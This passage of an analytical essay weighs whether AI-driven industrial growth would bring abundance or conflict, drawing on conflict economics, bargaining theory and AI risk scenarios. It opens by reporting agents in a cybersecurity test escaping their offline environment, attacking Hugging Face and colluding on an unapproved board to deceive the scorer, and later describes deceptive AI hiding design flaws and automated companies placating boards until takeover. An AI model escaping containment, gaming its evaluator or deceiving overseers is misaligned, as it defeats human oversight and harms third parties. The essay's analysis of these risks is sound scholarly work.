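Something similar has happened outside such experiments. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Tieman and Markou note that few of the agents involved refused. Autonomy and shared behaviour were enough to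 cause this without any doubling of factories.

### Companies run by machines

People could also lose control to AI systems that each seem to be doing their job. Critch, who later co-wrote the scenario in which solar panels replace farmland, described how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, AI software takes over management, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else.

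For years the web sells people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can show a court that it has harmed consumers. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or just placating them. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The web then uses up or ruins farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

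Critch tells the story three times, with different jobs automated first, and it ends the same way each time. In one version, governments demand detailed reports from companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and grow faster, so stricter countries give in or fall behind. Fixing or closing one company wouldn't help much, because its rivals would take over its business. Critch argues the same process could unfold slowly or quickly. If so, slower growth alone would not make people safe, though it would give them more time to notice the damage.

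But competition alone can't explain this ending. A company could be just as automated with an AI that served its shareholders, who would want to stay alive. Each company might still pollute, because it would keep the profit and suffer little of the harm, but governments already restrict pollution for that reason. Everyone would die only if governments failed to restrict it for years, or if the AI in many companies stopped serving its owners. The second is much more likely if the companies use similar models with the same hidden goal.

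### Factories that copy only on instruction

Machines can multiply quickly without controlling their own replication. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Freitas and Merkle, describes a nanotechnology design in which tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces assemble more arms. The number of arms doubles repeatedly until the surfaces are full. Growth stops if the arms lose their outside supply of ready-made parts, power or control signals. Freitas and Merkle call the system "inherently safe".

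*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed a larger version, a self-contained factory under central control. Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that even very fast manufacturing never requires machines that copy themselves autonomously. An ordinary robot factory could follow the same principle. It might start a production run only after receiving a signed order and depend on control chips from a separately managed plant.

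These designs remove one danger, since a factory without orders or chips can't keep building machines. But the orders themselves could still be dangerous. A government could order weapons, and a deceptive AI could hide a flaw in a design that people then approved. Checking every order by hand would also become impossible. If a million orders a day each took one minute to check, the work would need about 2,100 people on eight-hour shifts, and more than 2 million after ten doublings. Limiting the supply of chips would be more practical, because it would cap the number of new machines without anyone having to read each order.

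### AI as a resource

Drexler applies the same idea to AI itself. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". Animals have a drive to survive because those without one left no descendants, whereas developers train AI to perform tasks and don't score it on its own survival. Drexler therefore expects that AI could be extremely capable without lasting goals of its own, although he accepts that someone could build a system that had them.

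Drexler favours separate systems that would do bounded tasks under human direction, like the teams in a space programme, where nobody understands the whole project and no single agent controls it. To stop the systems from colluding, he would give them opposing roles and different training, and limit communication between them.

The experiments partly support him. In Vaid's large teams, almost no agents cheated when they saw no work by others, so limiting communication can help. But models trained differently may still make many of the same errors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face set up a communication channel that nobody had given them. Drexler argues that bounded tasks give a system no reason to seek power, and these agents' task was bounded, since they only had to do well on a test. They may not have been seeking power, but they still broke out of their environment to get a better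 score, so limiting what a system has to achieve doesn't limit how it will try to achieve it.

His comparison with evolution also depends on who decides which machines to copy. As long as people choose to copy the machines that do useful work, there is little pressure for machines to develop a drive to multiply. But if factories competed simply by growing faster than one another, whatever multiplied best would spread, much as in evolution.

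### Whether competition would force autonomy

The usual objection to all these designs is that they would lose to faster competitors, because a company or army that waited for human approval would be slower than one that didn't. Developments in 2026 give this objection some support. Vaid writes that the use of teams of agents has risen sharply this year, and describes agents that act with little human direction as ubiquitous. Overeagerness is the largest category in the collection of user complaints, with 1,566 reports, so people are evidently giving agents enough freedom to cause this kind of trouble.

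Drexler sees the same developments as evidence for his view, because developers increasingly combine many AI components and give each a limited task. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a team of agents may have a narrow job and still do it without asking anyone. The user complaints also suggest why people allow this, since most software mistakes are easy to undo. Owners of heavy machinery would have more reason to insist on approval, at least until the machines had a good record. Competition favours honesty as well as autonomy, because customers want agents that don't cheat. This may be one reason the leading companies' newest models cheat so little, although customers can reward only the honesty they can observe.

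How much a company loses by asking permission depends on what it has to ask about. Getting approval for every robot movement would be far too slow, but getting it for each new factory might delay growth only slightly. If a review added one week to a doubling time of one year, then by the same arithmetic as for the faulty robots, unsupervised factories that started as 1 per cent of the total would need about 350 years to reach half. Rivals might drop the reviews much sooner to gain a small advantage, but they would not have to drop them to survive. If factories doubled every month, the same one-week review would let the unsupervised ones reach half in about three years. Limits on autonomy are therefore much easier to keep while growth is still fairly slow.

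## Whether plenty removes reasons to fight

Governments would find it easier to limit the autonomy of their factories if they had less reason to fear or attack one another. Abundant machines might help, since a country with all the energy, food and metal it can use has little to gain by invading its neighbour. This argument is good for wars over resources but weaker for the wars most likely to threaten humanity's survival, because countries may still want a bigger share as the total grows, and powerful countries also fight over things machines can't produce.

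### Why a fair share might be enough

In his 2018 talk, Drexler compares a 50 per cent increase in the resources two parties share with a thousandfold increase. Suppose each party starts with 50 units. If the total grows from 100 to 150 and one party takes 90 per cent, the other has only 15 units, down from 50. If the total grows to 100,000, a party with just 10 per cent has 10,000 units, or 200 times what it started with.

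Drexler concludes that each party does best by aiming for a division the others consider reasonably fair, since a grab for more could start a conflict that destroyed these gains. He thinks fighting over resources in the South China Sea, for example, would look absurd once everyone knew such growth was coming. In a 2024 article with the same title as his talk, he adds that people can have enough of some things, and that many people can share information without using it up. But leaders would have to understand these prospects in advance, or they would keep planning for scarcity.

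Drexler measures the value of resources by their logarithm, so every doubling adds the same value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The table uses this measure to show how much value one party gains, compared with its original 50 units.

| Growth in the total | Gain from taking 50 per cent | Gain from taking 90 per cent | Difference |
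|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| By half | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 0.59 |

The difference between what a party gains from taking nearly everything and what it gains from a fair share is 0.59 in every row, so a party that thought this difference worth fighting for before the growth should think so afterwards too. A fair share looks almost as good as the whole when the total is huge because it brings 92 per cent of the larger gain after thousandfold growth, compared with 41 per cent after growth by half.

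Adding the risk of failure doesn't change this. Suppose that a party tries to take 90 per cent and ends up with 10 per cent if it fails. If p is the chance of failure, the expected gain and the expected loss are equal when

(1 − p) ln(0.9/0.5) = p ln(0.5/0.1)

This gives a p of about 27 per cent, and grabbing is the better choice whenever the chance of failure is lower than that. The total cancels out, so the threshold is the same in a poor world and in one a thousand times richer.

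### When growth does discourage a grab

The threshold falls if a failed grab destroys the growth. If failure put the grabber back to its original 50 units, it would lose 6.91 in value, and grabbing would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure was below about 8 per cent. A war between major powers could realistically do this by wrecking the chip factories and power stations that the growth depended on.

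But nuclear weapons already have much of this effect. If a failed attack left the attacker with 1 per cent of its present wealth, the threshold would be about 11 per cent even without growth. If the war also destroyed a thousandfold expansion, the threshold would fall to about 5 per cent. Plenty would strengthen a deterrent that already exists, which would help, but less than Drexler's account implies.

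The party under threat would also fear losing everything. If it gave in and kept 10 per cent, it would still be 200 times richer than before. By the same measure, it should fight for its half only if the chance of destroying the growth was below about 23 per cent. A ruthless government might therefore expect its threats to succeed, and two governments that each expected the other to give in could end up at war. But the threatened party has another reason to resist, because giving in once invites further demands.

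Plenty helps much more if people's wants have a limit, which the logarithm does not allow for. Suppose the value of wealth is x/(x + 1), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it, where x is a person's wealth as a multiple of today's fair share. If death has a value of zero, a leader today would accept up to a 22 per cent chance of dying to have 90 per cent of the wealth instead of 50. After thousandfold growth, the same leader would accept a chance of only about one in 2,250.

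If people want little more once they have plenty, hardly anyone would risk their life for a larger share. That assumption is reasonable for food, housing and medicine, but doubtful for governments, which may always want more factories and larger armies. Even personal wants may grow along with the economy, because people tend to treat former luxuries as necessities once everyone has them.

Drexler acknowledges that the logarithm alone doesn't prove his point. He notes in a footnote that most people would be far more eager to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million, although the two doublings are equal on a logarithmic scale. His argument depends on how the choice looks to people now, and he stresses that leaders must make what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion.

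An industrial explosion would probably feel to leaders like a series of decisions. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If the first took four years and each of the others took one to three, the whole expansion would take 13 to 31 years. Leaders would get used to each new level of wealth and then choose again between half and most of the next increase. An early agreement on how to share the whole expansion could replace many decisions with one, if the countries expected each other to keep it after the balance of power shifted.

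### Coffee and oil

Economists who study violent conflict have found that the way a society gets rich matters as well as how rich it becomes. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, model an economy with two industries, one that relies heavily on workers and one that relies heavily on equipment and other capital. People can work in either industry, or they can live by taking what others produce, as thieves or guerrillas do. They keep switching to whatever pays better until the number of raiders, x, satisfies

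A(x)/x = w/Y

Here A(x) is the share of all income that x raiders can take, w is the wage, and Y is the income the economy would have if everybody worked. A boom in the labour-heavy industry raises wages faster than total income, so raiders leave to take jobs. A boom in the capital-heavy industry draws resources away from the industry that employs most people. Wages fall while there is more to steal, so more people become raiders.

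For example, in a society of 100 people, x raiders might be able to take a share of 0.02√x of total output, Y. If wages would make up half of Y when everyone works, 16 people become raiders, but if wages would make up only a quarter, 64 do. A society can therefore become much more violent even as its total output grows.

Colombia's civil war provided a good test, because the country exported both coffee, which takes a lot of labour to grow, and oil, which takes little labour to extract. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) used records of violence in more than 950 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. World coffee prices fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. As a result, the average coffee-growing municipality had 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more right-wing paramilitary attacks and 14 per cent more deaths than places that grew no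 coffee. Wages and working hours also fell more in coffee areas, so people there gave up less income by joining an armed group.

Oil had the opposite effect. Its price rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality rose by an extra 14 per cent. In an earlier draft, Dube and Vargas (2008) described how armed groups profited from oil. Thieves had drilled so many holes in Colombia's main pipeline that people called it "the flute", and the mayors of six oil towns had given one paramilitary group control of more than half their budgets.

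Sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold were more like oil. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in the coffee areas, which counts against the explanation that ruined coffee farmers had turned to growing coca, the raw material for cocaine, and that the drug trade had caused the violence.

Studies of other countries broadly agree. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined 46 natural experiments in which world prices changed for reasons unrelated to local fighting. On average, price changes had no effect on conflict, because higher oil prices increased it and higher farm prices reduced it. In coffee areas of Peru and Colombia, for example, their estimate implies that a 190 per cent rise in coffee prices reduced attacks by 55 per cent.

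The finding about oil is firmer than the one about farming. When Blair and colleagues allowed the true effect to differ from study to study, the effect of farm prices shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. One reason may be that some farms need few workers. In one study they discuss, higher banana prices made conflict worse only where bananas grew on large plantations.

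Farm prices also seem to affect the deadliest conflicts. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, studied 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. A fairly large rise in the prices of a country's farm exports (one standard deviation) made the start of a civil war about 30 per cent less likely. This result is statistically significant when each crop has a fixed weight in the price index, but not when the weights follow changes in what a country exports. Ciccone prefers fixed weights because an approaching war can itself change exports. He found mostly no significant effect for minerals and oil, but he combined them in a single index, which may have hidden their separate effects.

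### Why robots are more like oil

A fully automated economy would be more like an oil field than a coffee farm, because nearly all income would go to whoever owned the machines and very little to wages. In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's formula, w/Y would fall towards zero, and almost everyone could gain by raiding.

Free goods might not prevent fighting. In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, fixed payments to everyone don't reduce raiding, because people receive them whether they raid or not. Wage subsidies do reduce it, because people lose them if they stop working. A basic income that stopped for anyone who joined a militia might work the same way. The model leaves out the possibility that comfortable people wouldn't want to risk their lives for more, which could matter a great deal if goods were nearly free.

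The comparison with oil has another weakness. The model assumes that fighting requires more labour, relative to capital, than the rest of the economy does. This is true of guerrillas with rifles but would be false of an army of robots. A warlord with drones would not need to recruit unemployed farmers, who would have little chance of defeating the drones themselves. The danger would then depend more on how many groups controlled armed machines than on how many people were poor.

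How easily attackers can seize the wealth also matters. *Oil price shocks and conflict escalation*, a study of 132 countries from 1962 to 2009 by Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei, found that oil windfalls made conflict worse in countries with a lot of oil on land but reduced it in countries with a lot of oil at sea. In a VoxEU summary, they note that both kinds of oil need similar amounts of capital, so capital alone can't explain the difference. They suggest this is because rebels can loot oil on land, while offshore oil mainly pays for the government's forces.

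A well-guarded robot factory might be more like an offshore platform. Automation could then make civil wars rarer, though partly because nobody could challenge the people in power. All this evidence comes from conflicts within countries, mostly fairly poor ones, and such conflicts are very unlikely to cause extinction. Still, it shows that extra wealth can encourage violence when someone else could capture it, which could also be true between countries.

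### Why rich countries rarely invade one another

Rich countries with open markets seem to have fewer reasons to go to war. *The Capitalist Peace* (Gartzke 2007) found that economic development, free markets and similar interests between countries are each associated with fewer military disputes. Gartzke argues that these factors explain the peace among democracies, which many researchers credit to democracy itself.

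Gartzke (2023), in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, explains how development could reduce the reasons to fight. More land means more wealth in a farming economy, but wealth in a modern economy depends more on skills, technology and finance, which are hard to capture. High wages also make soldiers expensive, so occupying another country costs more than buying the goods it would yield. Using three conflict datasets, he finds that battle deaths fall with development, both for developed countries and for their opponents.

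The evidence is weaker on whether wealth prevents wars altogether. As Gartzke notes, earlier tests found no significant link between a country's income per person and whether it fought other countries. One explanation is that two effects offset each other, since poor countries often can't afford to fight far from home and rich ones have less desire to conquer. Abundant machines could give every country the means to fight, whether or not they reduced its desire to conquer. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine also showed that a leader may pursue territory even when it makes little economic sense.

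Researchers disagree about why capitalism would bring peace, and even about how to define capitalism. Mousseau (2013) objects to definitions so broad that they include slavery and Soviet communism, because capitalism would then be associated with war as well as peace. The disagreement matters here because only some of the explanations depend on human labour.

Gartzke's explanation depends heavily on occupation being expensive and wealth coming from people's skills. Robots would make an occupying army cheap and shift the source of wealth back to physical things such as factories, mines and land for solar panels. A conqueror who controlled the software could keep captured factories running without the workers' cooperation. The owner might prevent this by erasing the software before surrendering, which would make the factories much less attractive to capture than an oil field. Raw materials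 would also remain a poor reason for war as long as they were plentiful and cheap to buy.

In *Capitalist Development and Civil War*, Mousseau (2012) attributes peace to markets in which people freely exchange goods, services and labour by contract. He argues that people who live by such contracts come to hold liberal values. If so, ending paid work would remove one of the main ways people learn those values, though they might still buy and sell other things.

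Automation might weaken other explanations less. McDonald argues that private property and competitive markets make leaders less able to enrich themselves and more responsive to the public. That restraint could last if many people owned the machines, but probably not if the government owned them all. *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (Fearon 2008) starts from what a conqueror would do with taxes. If a democracy's citizens would give conquered people the same rights they have, they would have little to gain by conquering another democracy. This holds only if voters keep control of their government and don't take the factories while leaving the people outside the border.

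Trade might also do less to prevent war. Countries that depend on each other's workers and factories lose a lot if they fight. But according to Binder, many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base once they no longer need labour. A country that could make almost everything at home would have less reason to seize foreign resources, but it would also lose less by ending trade with its neighbours. The peace among rich trading countries is therefore only moderate evidence that an even richer automated world would be peaceful.

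### What machines can't make more plentiful

Growth helps very little with goods whose value depends on having more than other people. Only one country can be the most powerful, however rich all of them become. Suppose that a government cares only about the ratio of its wealth to its rival's. Starting from an equal split, seizing 90 per cent of their combined wealth would multiply that ratio by nine, and falling to 10 per cent would divide it by nine. On a logarithmic scale, the possible gain and loss are equal, so the government benefits on average from trying to seize the larger share whenever it is more likely to succeed than fail. The prospect of destroying all the growth would not deter such a government if its rival would lose just as much.

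Few governments care only about rank. Drexler also thinks that plenty could make inequality easier to bear, and imagines a future in which billionaires build starships while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. Some people would still be richer than others, but nobody would be hungry. This is a fair point about luxuries, but power over other people is different, because one side can gain it only if the other loses freedom. Drexler accepts that the desire for such power remains a problem, and connects it to the fear that a stronger party will use its strength against a weaker one.

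Particular places are also scarce. Robots could build many new cities, but people who fight over Jerusalem would not accept another city in its place. A government may want a province because its citizens consider it part of the nation, even if the province costs more to run than it pays in taxes. Drexler traces war to tribes competing for land, but he writes that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have since become causes in their own right. He expects the effects of past competition to persist even if the competition disappeared.

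Rich countries already fight mainly over other countries' policies and governments. Gartzke finds that development increases such conflicts, often far from home, while reducing conflicts over territory. Wars over policy can also attract more participants. Iraq seized Kuwait for its oil and cash, which it would have had to share with any ally, and it fought alone. The United States assembled 33 other countries to reverse the invasion, since restoring Kuwait was worth as much to each of them however many took part.

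Wars over policy usually kill fewer people than wars over territory. But Gartzke puts the two world wars among the rare cases in which developed countries fought over policies of fundamental importance, and he expects such wars to be particularly bloody. These are the wars most likely to threaten humanity's survival, so plenty could end many smaller conflicts and still have only a modest effect on w, the risk of extinction through war. Disputes over who should control advanced AI could easily be fundamental policy disputes of this kind, because neither side could settle them by offering the other more goods.

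### The years before plenty

Even where plenty would remove a reason to fight, it might come too late. Physical goods would probably become more expensive before they became cheap, and Binder thinks everyone could live like a wealthy American only after a decade or so of full automation. Countries and companies would also reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another, leaving less for consumers.

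The effect on civil conflict might change during these years. If the construction boom brought more people into factories, as Binder thinks plausible, it could raise wages and so discourage violence, much as high coffee prices did in Colombia. Once robots took over those jobs, the economy would become more like an oil economy. The risk could be highest just afterward, when people had lost their wages but goods were not yet cheap enough to make up for it.

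In the early years of the boom, countries would want more chips, metals, electrical equipment and good industrial sites. Buying these would usually be cheaper than fighting for them, but a government that feared being cut off might try to secure its supplies by force. The prospect of later abundance could deter it only if it expected a share. Governments would find that easier to believe if they agreed on how to divide the gains before the boom, while none of them yet knew which would have the most machines.

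## Whether unequal growth causes wars and hurry

An early agreement on how to divide the gains would do little good if the country with the most machines could later ignore it. Machines are unlikely to multiply at the same speed everywhere, since some countries have better AI, more chips and cheaper power. A country that was falling behind might attack while it could still win. It would probably be more likely to try to catch up by handing its factories and weapons to AI systems that nobody had had time to test.

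### Why states fight when a deal would be better for both

War destroys things, so two states have less to divide after fighting than before. If both can see roughly how a war would end, they could agree on a similar division at once and avoid the losses. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that any account of war between rational states has to explain why they don't do this, and he found two convincing reasons.

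One reason is that states know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and have good reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904–05, many Russians had a very low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan could not correct this by saying its forces were good, because Russia would not have believed it, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to the race for superintelligence, predicts that AI will make this problem worse. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show which algorithms it runs. Factories are easier to count, though a rival could still misjudge how quickly they could switch from making tractors to making drones.

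The other reason is a commitment problem. A bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it. The rising state may sincerely promise to be generous, but no world government exists to hold it to the promise. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, and that it need not expect an invasion. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger.

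*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can make war unavoidable even if both sides know everything about each other. Powell thinks that researchers have relied too much on bluffing and ignorance to explain war. For example, Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

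### How large a shift makes an attack pay

Suppose two states start with equal industrial capacity, and one doubles its capacity every year while the other stands still. The second state's share of their joint capacity falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one year and to 1/5 after two. A gap of the same size opens if both states double every year but one starts two years earlier. It will have four times the other's capacity when the other starts, and the ratio will stay the same for as long as they grow at the same rate.

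To see how tempting an attack would be, suppose the two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, and each values next year's prize at 0.9 times this year's (a discount factor of 0.9). A prize of 1 a year forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, today. Each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of capacity. War destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the winner takes the rest permanently. For simplicity, suppose the declining state's share drops from 1/2 to 1/5 all at once after the first year.

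If the declining state attacks at once, it can expect half of 10(1 − d), or 5(1 − d). If it keeps the peace, the most that the rising state can give it in the first year is the whole prize, worth 1. After that, the rising state has to offer only what its weakened rival could expect from a war, which is 0.2(1 − d) a year, worth 1.8(1 − d) today. Attacking is better if

5(1 − d) > 1 + 1.8(1 − d)

This is true unless war destroys more than about 69 per cent of the prize. Even if the rising state gave up everything it has this year, it would not prevent the attack.

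The 69 per cent threshold is at the top of a wide range, because the result depends heavily on who sets the terms of peace. The calculation assumes, as Fearon does, that the rising state makes demands its rival can only accept or fight, so the rising state keeps everything the two save by not fighting. In Powell's version the declining state makes the offers, and an attack is worthwhile only if war destroys less than about 18 per cent. If the two states shared the savings equally, the threshold would be about 29 per cent.

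Speed matters just as much. In the next table, the rising state keeps doubling, its rival does not grow, and the rising state sets the terms.

| Time the rising state takes to double | Rival's share after one year | Attack pays if war destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 2 years | 41 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 3 years | 44 per cent | 2 per cent |

Slower growth helps because the rising state can offset each year's shift in power with that year's concessions. A fully automated economy would probably double every one to three years, and the temptation to attack could be strong or almost absent depending on the speed. But even with slower growth, the concessions would be so large that few governments would be willing to explain them to their voters. If the economy doubled every three years and war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, the rising state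 would have to hand over about 81 per cent of the first year's prize to keep the peace.

An advantage for whoever strikes first also makes peace harder, and fast, autonomous weapons might create one. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40 per cent chance if its rival does. By Powell's formula, very patient states then have no stable peace if war would destroy less than about 17 per cent of what they are fighting over. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme ideas about the benefits of attacking first, they did not think an attack was inevitable whatever diplomats agreed. But a first-strike advantage leaves less room for a deal when states already disagree about something else.

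Some concessions change the balance of power. Whoever held the Golan Heights in 1967 had a military advantage, so giving them up would have weakened a country in every later negotiation. A treaty that limited robot factories would have the same problem. Powell finds that a series of small concessions can still keep the peace, and that a sudden jump in power causes war. If war would destroy 20 per cent of what the two sides are fighting over, a concession would make war certain only if it raised the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Countries could therefore limit their factories more safely in small, matching steps than all at once.

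### Nuclear weapons and a growing prize

Nuclear weapons make most of these attacks irrational. If each side could still retaliate after an attack, war would probably destroy far more than 69 per cent of everything worth having. Nuclear weapons also make power depend less on industrial capacity, since a state with a fifth of the joint capacity can deter an attack if its missiles would survive it. If the odds in the example stayed even despite the shift in capacity, attacking would never be worthwhile.

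The danger returns if growth threatens a state's nuclear deterrent. A vastly larger industrial base might build effective missile defences, or enough sensors and underwater drones to track every submarine. A state that saw this coming would have to decide whether to act before it lost its deterrent, and the loss could be sudden, as in the one-step example. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* lists undermining nuclear deterrence among the ways superintelligence could give one country complete dominance. It is far from certain, however, that advanced AI would upset the nuclear balance. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also considers the possibility that AI would mainly make destructive weapons available to more people.

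Growth of the prize can make attacking more or less attractive. If the prize doubles permanently after the first year, whether or not the states fight, the 69 per cent threshold rises to about 83 per cent, because more of the prize then lies in the future, when the declining state will be weak. If a war in the first year would prevent the doubling, the threshold falls to about 29 per cent. If a war would prevent growth of more than about 2.2-fold, attacking is never worthwhile, because even a weak state's share of the larger prize is too valuable to risk.

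Drexler's argument from plenty is much stronger if war would end the growth. But a government that expected to capture its rival's factories intact would see the growth as another reason to fight.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The examples assume that one state races ahead while its rival stands still. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could come to produce more than 99 per cent of world output by growing faster than the others, without attacking anyone. Growth might speed up as an economy gets larger, since a larger economy can build more robots and do more research. If two countries instead doubled at the same steady rate, their relative size would stay the same. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another and at first grows by 20 per cent a year while the smaller grows by 10 per cent. If each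 economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, the larger will be six times the size of the smaller after four years.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow such a bloc, a country would first need more than half of world output. Davidson finds it plausible that the leader in AI could reach that share, since a rise comparable to Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

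A stronger objection is that other countries can copy the leader's discoveries by buying a robot and taking it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would make a great deal of money by helping, say, German factories build robots, but those robots would then be in Germany. To outgrow everyone else, a government would have to stop its own companies from making such sales and accept slower growth for a while. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is very unsure how hard that would be, and thinks the most likely case is a bloc of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

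His analysis deliberately leaves out military action, so it doesn't show whether rivals would wait to see the outcome. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the rest could make its lead permanent, so rivals would have an obvious reason not to wait.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models how a lead in AI might last. A leader with better AI uses it more widely, learns from using it, and spends the extra income on more hardware, while the follower copies and invests. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The results varied with the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. The two sides tended to converge in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, and the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within twenty years in 39 to 62 per cent. In the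 remaining runs the gap tended to widen slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years.

These percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. About 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps occurred in runs where AI progress fed on itself. Sytsma let the strength of this effect vary from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so it was positive in roughly 62 per cent of runs. Anyone who expects copying to win could choose a different range and get far fewer extreme gaps. The model also assumes that AI always does what its operators want, and it leaves out alliances and war.

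Sytsma's results on timing are more useful. He simulated a follower that responded once the leader was five times as rich, such as by restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains. The strongest response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only about 12 per cent of cases with it. Acting earlier generally worked better. If governments believe this, a country that is slightly behind has a reason to act before it knows whether the gap will become serious, much like Fearon's declining state.

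### Would anyone actually attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt states to fight over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches human abilities across most tasks. A state might want to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or deny them to a rival. According to the newsletter Import AI, their research suggests the danger is greatest if leaders believe AI will be very powerful. People who advise governments therefore face an awkward choice, because explaining how much AI could change the world might make an attack more likely.

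*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and concludes that rivals might have a rational case for attacking first. If that country could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave others alone, its rivals would have little reason to risk nuclear war. The essay suggests looking into lie detectors for leaders, and into AI that would refuse to help its own government dominate other countries. Such AI would be useful only if outsiders could check that it would really refuse, and verifying an AI system's goals is still an unsolved problem.

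There is a good case that such wars are unlikely, at least between nuclear powers. To start one, a leader would have to believe that a huge shift in power was coming soon, that an attack would prevent it, and that the retaliation would be bearable. Bombing factories would often only delay the shift. If a country's machines double every year, destroying half sets it back one year and destroying three-quarters sets it back two. The victim would still have its designs and engineers, and a much stronger wish to build weapons. To stop the growth for good, the attacker would have to occupy the country, which a nuclear power would be unlikely to allow.

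Copying the leader's technology is also much cheaper than fighting, so the spread of technology that makes it hard for one country to outgrow the rest of the world also gives the country in second place an alternative to war. The historical record is somewhat reassuring too. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, though Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

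A deliberate, all-out preventive war between great powers therefore seems improbable. Sabotage or a limited strike on a few chip plants is easier to imagine, because a government could tell itself that the fighting would stop there. Automated defences would make that assumption dangerous. In a scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, governments show toughness in negotiations by programming "red lines" into fleets of tens of millions of drones. One violation sets off a counterattack that crosses another line, and the leaders can't call off the machines without looking weak. The fighting grows into a global war that kills almost everyone. Programming a response in advance makes a threat more believable, but it removes the time that leaders have used to step back from past crises.

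### Companies against governments

A company that owned its own mines, factories and robots could also become a military power. Critch and Tsimerman describe how robotics companies might end up fighting governments without anyone planning it. In their scenario, legislatures can't agree on how to regulate the companies. Employees come to trust their employer's robots more than the state to protect them, and those who disagree leave. Then foreign drones spy on one company, which shoots them down and attacks their base abroad without permission. When its own government sends in the police, the company launches a secret cyberattack to distract the government. The government traces the attack and responds with military force, and robotics companies elsewhere conclude that they will be next.

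This is a commitment problem too. The government is losing power relative to the company, so it has reason to act early. It could promise not to seize the company's factories, but it might well break that promise once the robots were under its control. The company could promise to stay obedient, but nobody could enforce that promise once the company no longer needed the government.

Growth would probably have to be much faster than expected for a company to outgrow the rest of the world before its government reacted. Davidson considers a company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company would need about nine doublings to overtake everyone else. That would take nine months if it doubled every month, but nine to twenty-seven years if each doubling took one to three years. Davidson thinks a company could outgrow the world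 but probably won't. A company could threaten a government long before it reached that size, especially if the government was weak or relied on the company's robots for defence. But governments can tax, inspect and break up companies, and they usually have years of warning before a firm becomes that large.

### Bargaining with AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the theory to conflict between people and AI systems with different goals. He considers AI roughly as powerful as people, since far stronger systems would have no need to bargain with them.

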